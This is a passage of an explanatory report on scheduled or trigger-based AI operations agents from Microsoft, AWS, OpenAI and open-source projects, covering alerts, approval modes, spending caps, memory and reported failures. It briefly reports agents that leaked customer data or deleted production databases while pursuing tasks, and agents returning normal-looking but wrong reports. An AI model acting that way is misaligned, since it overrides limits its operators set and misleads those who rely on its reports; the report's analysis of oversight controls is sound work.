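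Anthropic's published comparison provides little evidence of how well the notes work, because it ran each of two setups only once and they differed in several ways. Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 for a program for making video games, once by itself and once in a system with separate planning and checking agents. The larger system cost over 20 times as much and produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. A more direct test would be to plant an unfinished repair or a suspicious reading in one session, then count how often the next session acts on it with and without a structured handover.

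In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a feature that lets agents review recent work and select memories to keep for future tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). This could help with recurring mistakes, since a review of many sessions can find a pattern that no single session would show. But Anthropic notes that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Claude may leave an odd login out of its notes because it seems unimportant, and then be unable to connect it to a second one later.

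## Always-on AI agents in operations and security, 2024 to 2026

Companies already sell agents that look after cloud services, and they often describe them as always on. Amazon Web Services introduced its DevOps Agent as an "always-on, autonomous on-call engineer". Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent does similar work on Microsoft's cloud, and customers pay a fixed charge for "always-on flow". This charge covers keeping the agent available, but the language model runs only when something starts it, and Microsoft explains that the charge "doesn't mean the agent is actively processing work".

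The same goes for an agent that searches code for security flaws and for two general-purpose agents that wake up on a timer:

| Agent | What starts a run | What ends it | What remains for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | An alert, a schedule or a person | A report or a repair | Notes and lessons from past incidents |
| AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) | A ticket, an alarm, a schedule or a person | A likely cause and a repair plan | Memories of past investigations and a map of the system |
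| OpenAI's Codex Security | A change to the code | Findings with suggested fixes | A description of how someone might attack the code |
| OpenClaw | A timer, normally every 30 minutes | The end of the agent's turn | The conversation and a checklist |
| Nous Research's Hermes Agent | A timer that the user sets | A short reply, or none | The conversation |

All five products use schedules or triggers to start bounded runs, and none keeps a model working continuously on a goal such as "keep the server up". They differ more in what the agent may do during a run and in who notices if the next run never starts.

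### From an alert to an investigation

Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Alerts* explains how the Azure agent receives its tasks. Azure Monitor, a separate service, checks logs and measurements against rules.

1. A rule in Azure Monitor raises an alert.
2. A scanner looks for new alerts every minute.
3. The scanner marks the alert as acknowledged and opens an investigation, unless one is already open for the same rule.
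4. The agent examines logs, measurements and recent software releases, then proposes or makes a repair.
5. Another program checks every two minutes whether the alert has closed. When it has, the agent writes a summary of the cause.

In a Microsoft demonstration, the alert rules ran every five minutes, so a failure would take up to six minutes to reach the agent, or three minutes on average, plus any delay in collecting the logs.

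An alert stays marked as new until the scanner acknowledges it, so a scanner that misses a minute can find the alert on its next pass. But the scanner acknowledges the alert before it opens the investigation. If it crashed between these steps, it would find no new alert after restarting, so it wouldn't open the investigation. The ZooKeeper controller described earlier had a bug of this kind. Microsoft may guard against this failure in ways it doesn't describe.

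The default settings leave a larger gap. Azure Monitor grades alerts from Sev0 (critical) to Sev4. When a customer connects the agent, Microsoft sets up one response plan, which covers only Sev3 ("informational") alerts. The customer has to add plans for the others. A customer who changed nothing would have an agent that acts on minor alerts without asking and ignores critical ones. This default is cautious, since mistakes on minor alerts probably do less harm, but it isn't what most people would expect of an always-on engineer.

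AWS's agent similarly depends on outside detectors. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent starts investigating when a ticketing system forwards a ticket, another monitoring product sends an event, or a person asks it to.

### When one problem sets off many alarms

A single fault can raise dozens of alarms, and an agent that investigated each one separately would waste most of its effort. Both companies therefore combine alarms, though either method can hide a second problem behind the first.

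Microsoft merges alerts from the same rule. If a rule fires again within three hours while its investigation is still open, the alert is added to the count instead of starting a new investigation. Suppose a backup job pushes a server's processor above its limit at 1 a.m., and an intruder's program does the same at 2:30. If the first investigation is still open, the second alert only raises the count from 1 to 2. If it has closed, the agent reopens it, which is better, but starts from an explanation that no longer applies. Customers can turn merging off, but a noisy rule then becomes expensive.

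AWS's agent compares each new incident with investigations from roughly the last 20 minutes, checking the components involved, their locations and when the trouble began. If the incident seems related, the agent links it to the existing investigation and passes on the details. This can connect different alarms that share a cause, which Microsoft's rule can't do. Because the links depend on a model's judgement, AWS shows the reasoning for each one and lets people undo it.

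### Who approves a repair

Microsoft offers two modes. In "Review" mode the agent proposes a change to the customer's cloud resources and waits for an administrator to approve it. In "Autonomous" mode it makes the change and reports afterwards.

The default seems to have moved towards autonomy. In late 2025 Microsoft wrote that by default the agent never made changes to cloud resources without explicit human approval. In March 2026 Microsoft still listed Review as the default for incidents, with an agent-wide setting that also started at Review and overruled any plan that allowed more. By June, Microsoft listed Autonomous as the default for incident plans, and the agent-wide setting applied only where a plan had no mode of its own. (The same page still called Review "the default mode", so customers would do well to check.)

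Microsoft nevertheless recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. That seems right for security alerts in particular, because locking an account or disconnecting a machine can itself cause an outage, and an attacker who knows that a certain alert leads to a lockout can trigger that alert on purpose.

Even in review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls.

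Microsoft advises watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switching the kinds that people always approve to Autonomous. This is sensible for common repairs, but a few weeks provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If an administrator has approved 20 correct restarts in a row, the share of bad proposals could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 20 cases also come from an ordinary month, so they may not reveal restarts that would do damage under unusual conditions.

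AWS's agent could at first only read and advise. On 25 August 2026, AWS added the ability to make changes, which its *What's new* lists as off by default. Three days later, Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, described testing this ability on two faults from an AWS demonstration.

In the first test, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because restoring such a rule wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second test, the fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. Two tests are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the first shows that an agent can find the right repair and still leave the service down.

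AWS's standard role for the agent allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but for each approved change the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that change. The agent also refuses to delete resources such as servers and databases, or to alter permissions boundaries, even if the customer's role allows it and an administrator approves. An agent's ability to protect itself depends mostly on what actions it can take, so a rule that keeps it from changing its own limits is more useful than an instruction not to want to change them.

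Waiting for human approval delays repairs. If the agent has a repair ready at 3.10 a.m. and the administrator wakes up at 4, the service is down for those 50 minutes, more than a 99.9% target allows in a month. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that most businesses still have a person review critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. Businesses have some reason to be cautious, since agents pursuing a task have leaked customer data and taken important databases offline or deleted them.

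Until now, developers have tested agents one scenario at a time, which can't cover every case. To address this, AWS released a preview of a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026. The customer writes rules for an agent, and the service uses mathematical proof to verify that the agent can't break them.

A rule such as "never delete a production database" is a safety property, so a proof is the right tool for it. But an idle agent would also obey the rule, so the customer needs another way to find out whether the agent will get the server running. The proof also covers only the rules that somebody thought to write.

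### Stopping the agent, by accident or on purpose

An operator can stop an Azure agent with a button, and the agent then can't monitor anything until someone restarts it. The fixed charge continues until the operator deletes the agent. AWS's *Document history* for its agent records new instructions on 2 December 2026 for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes.

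A spending limit can also stop the Azure agent, possibly when it is most needed. Microsoft measures the agent's work in units. With Claude Opus 4.6, a typical investigation uses about 35 units and a full repair about 87. Customers can cap the monthly total, and the lowest cap is 500 units, or about 14 investigations. If a faulty release sets off 20 different alert rules on the third of the month, the agent could reach this cap the same day. It then becomes unavailable until the next month unless somebody raises the cap.

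Bounded tasks normally have a resource limit. An agent on a standing watch is most likely to reach such a limit when there is most trouble, because that is when its spending rises. A limit for each investigation, with an alarm when the monthly total runs high, would keep one runaway investigation from using up the month's budget.

The prices also explain why nobody has the model watch continuously. In a 2025 example, Microsoft assumed a price of $0.10 per unit, which made the fixed charge $292 a month. At that price, an investigation costs about $3.50. A quick question such as "show me recent alerts" uses nearly four units, so asking one every five minutes would cost about $3,300 a month, or 11 times the fixed charge. In the Microsoft blog post *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent*, dchelupati (2026) therefore advises customers to start with a narrow set of work and expand from there,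 and mentions that polling every 30 seconds is tempting.

Microsoft has built the same arrangement into its general platform for agents, where customers can create a "routine", which it defines as a trigger plus an action. During the preview, each routine has exactly one trigger, and a scheduled trigger can fire at most once every five minutes.

### Scheduled checks and what the agent remembers

An agent that responds only to alerts can't find problems that no rule covers, so both companies also let customers schedule other work, such as a daily log review. Microsoft presents this as a way to catch problems before they reach a threshold, and gives the examples of error rates that rise by 15% a day and a disk that will be full in three days.

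Whether the agent catches slow change depends on what the customer asks it to compare. One of Microsoft's sample instructions is to compare today's spending with the seven-day average and flag any increase of more than 20%. If spending rises by 4% every day, each day's figure is only about 17% above the average of the previous seven days. The increase never meets the condition for a flag, although spending more than triples in a month (1.04³⁰ ≈ 3.2). A capable model might notice the trend anyway, but a customer who wants to be sure can add a fixed limit to the instruction, like the 80% threshold for memory use in Microsoft's sample health check.

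The Azure agent keeps written notes between runs. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes an overview file of about 2,000 characters, which the agent reads at the start of every conversation. The overview points to longer files on particular subjects. Thirty minutes after the last activity in an investigation, the agent records the symptoms, the cause, what worked and what didn't.

These headings suit incidents that somebody has explained better than odd readings that led nowhere, which a shift worker would pass on in conversation. The agent also removes whatever it considers out of date from its own notes, so it could delete the one remark that would have made a later reading look suspicious.

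AWS's agent keeps memories for each alarm to help it recognise recurring causes. This should usually save time but occasionally mislead the agent. If the same memory leak has set off an alarm five times, the agent may settle on the leak too quickly the sixth time. In September 2026 AWS began storing a lesson whenever a customer corrects a failed investigation, which helps with mistakes that somebody notices.

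AWS also describes feeding what the agent learns into "evolving health baselines". A customer who relies on a moving baseline also needs a fixed one to catch a slow decline.

### Searching code for flaws

Security agents that look for flaws in code use a different trigger. OpenAI introduced Aardvark in 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. OpenAI said Aardvark continuously analysed code by monitoring commits, the individual changes that programmers save. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the agent now scans a project commit by commit, compares each change with a description of how someone might attack the project, and tests likely flaws in an isolated environment. It then suggests fixes for people to review.

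A commit is a good trigger for finding flaws that programmers introduce, because every such flaw arrives in one. But code can also become insecure without changing, as when researchers discover a new way to attack a library that a program has used for years. An agent that scanned only new commits would not recheck the old code. An agent told to "keep this code secure" therefore needs a second trigger, such as a published warning about a library or a yearly schedule for scanning all the code.

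The published results come from OpenAI itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* quotes the company's figures for 30 days of testing with outside customers. The agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical finding per 1,500 commits, and one finding of either severity per 106. At that rate, a team that makes 50 commits a day would have a finding to review roughly every two days, which seems manageable.

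OpenAI adds that repeated scans of the same projects became more precise over the test period, and that "noise" fell by 84% in the best case. Neither measure covers flaws that the agent missed, which are harder to count and matter more to a customer who stops looking for flaws in other ways.

### Agents with a heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run as their own general assistant. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how the agent wakes up at regular intervals, within its main conversation, so that the model can point out "anything that needs attention". The usual interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain OpenClaw login options for Anthropic's models. In what seems to be a later version, OpenClaw sets up a single job called "Proactive check", which also normally runs every 30 minutes.

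OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent, which is meant to contact the user only if it has something to report. The term has nearly the opposite meaning in a computer cluster, where silence means trouble.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has a similar feature. According to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the scheduled instruction tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing important has changed, so that it doesn't invent work. The agent can also end its turn with a marker that keeps the program from sending any message, but failures stay visible.

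A user who hears nothing for a day can't tell whether the agent checked 48 times and found nothing or stopped running the evening before. A daily message with the number of checks would resolve this with almost no extra work.

Nous Research's example of a heartbeat is to check every 15 minutes whether a set of automatic tests has finished, and to summarise the result when it has. This is an achievement goal with a timer, and the timer has no purpose once the tests are done. OpenClaw's task, "anything that needs attention", has no end or success test, and the conversation continues from one wake-up to the next. Of the five systems, OpenClaw comes closest to having a standing goal, although each turn still ends and a timer has to start the next one.

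### Reported results and known failures

The makers of the repair agents report large time savings. AWS says on its product page that staff at Western Governors University, an online US university, resolved an outage in 28 minutes with the agent's help, instead of an estimated two hours. For a service with a 99.9% availability target, 28 minutes is about two-thirds of the downtime allowed in a month, and two hours is nearly three times the allowance.

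The time without the agent is an estimate, though, because nobody resolved the same outage without it. AWS also chose which customers to feature. The figure is good evidence that the agent can save a lot of time on some incidents, but we can't infer much from it about the average.

One early customer had a different experience, complaining on a Microsoft community page in 2025 that the Azure agent never picked up the alerts they had set up. They said an engineer always had to prompt it, so they were paying for both the engineer and the agent. An always-on label makes this kind of failure harder to notice, though this is a single complaint about an early version, and the fault may have been in the customer's settings.

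AWS's own list of fixes is more informative than its success stories. AWS announced the general release of the agent in spring 2026, after a preview that began at its 2025 conference, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). In the weeks that followed, AWS recorded these repairs:

- On 27 May, the agent began to detect when it was repeating the same failing action, and to try something else. Wang and colleagues had recommended this kind of check for coding agents.
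- On 28 May, AWS gave it a separate tool for calculating dates, so that searches of the logs covered the period that people had asked about.
- On 1 June, AWS added a second way to search very large logs, because investigations had failed silently when the first way ran out of time.

The last two are more worrying. Somebody may notice the time and money used by an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent that searches the wrong hours can produce a normal-looking report that it found no errors.

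In October AWS added reviews that grade finished investigations as helpful or not helpful, and in November it began running them automatically on a sample. Reviews like these can catch a poor investigation but not one that never began, since there is nothing to grade.

### Who is watching

In these products, older software does the continuous monitoring. United Airlines, another customer on AWS's page, runs about 38,000 copies of a Dynatrace monitoring program across its systems. AWS's agent investigates only after Dynatrace has detected a problem and identified the layer of software responsible. To the extent that the airline's software has a maintenance goal, it is in those monitors and the rules written for them.

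People still have to notice some of the problems that agents investigate. At Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, a fault affected a partner company during an internal event, when the engineers were busy. Their monitoring showed nothing significant. The team took the problem to AWS's agent, which traced it to a code change in 20 to 30 minutes. AWS presents this as a success, and the investigation did succeed, but the agent started only because people already knew that something was wrong.

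AWS's agent can help with this by looking for patterns in past incidents and recommending changes to the alarms used as triggers. In one AWS example, an alarm on a login system goes off after 15 failures in 20 minutes, and the agent recommends 3 failures in 5 minutes. With one failure every two minutes, the old alarm would never go off, but the new one would go off four minutes after the first failure. The new alarm would also raise more false alarms, which is why AWS suggests such a change for critical systems.

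These recommendations draw on recorded incidents. The fault at Zenchef could lead to a new alarm because the team reported it. If a fault sets off no alarm and nobody reports it, the agent cannot learn from it, and nothing triggers the next run that might have found it.
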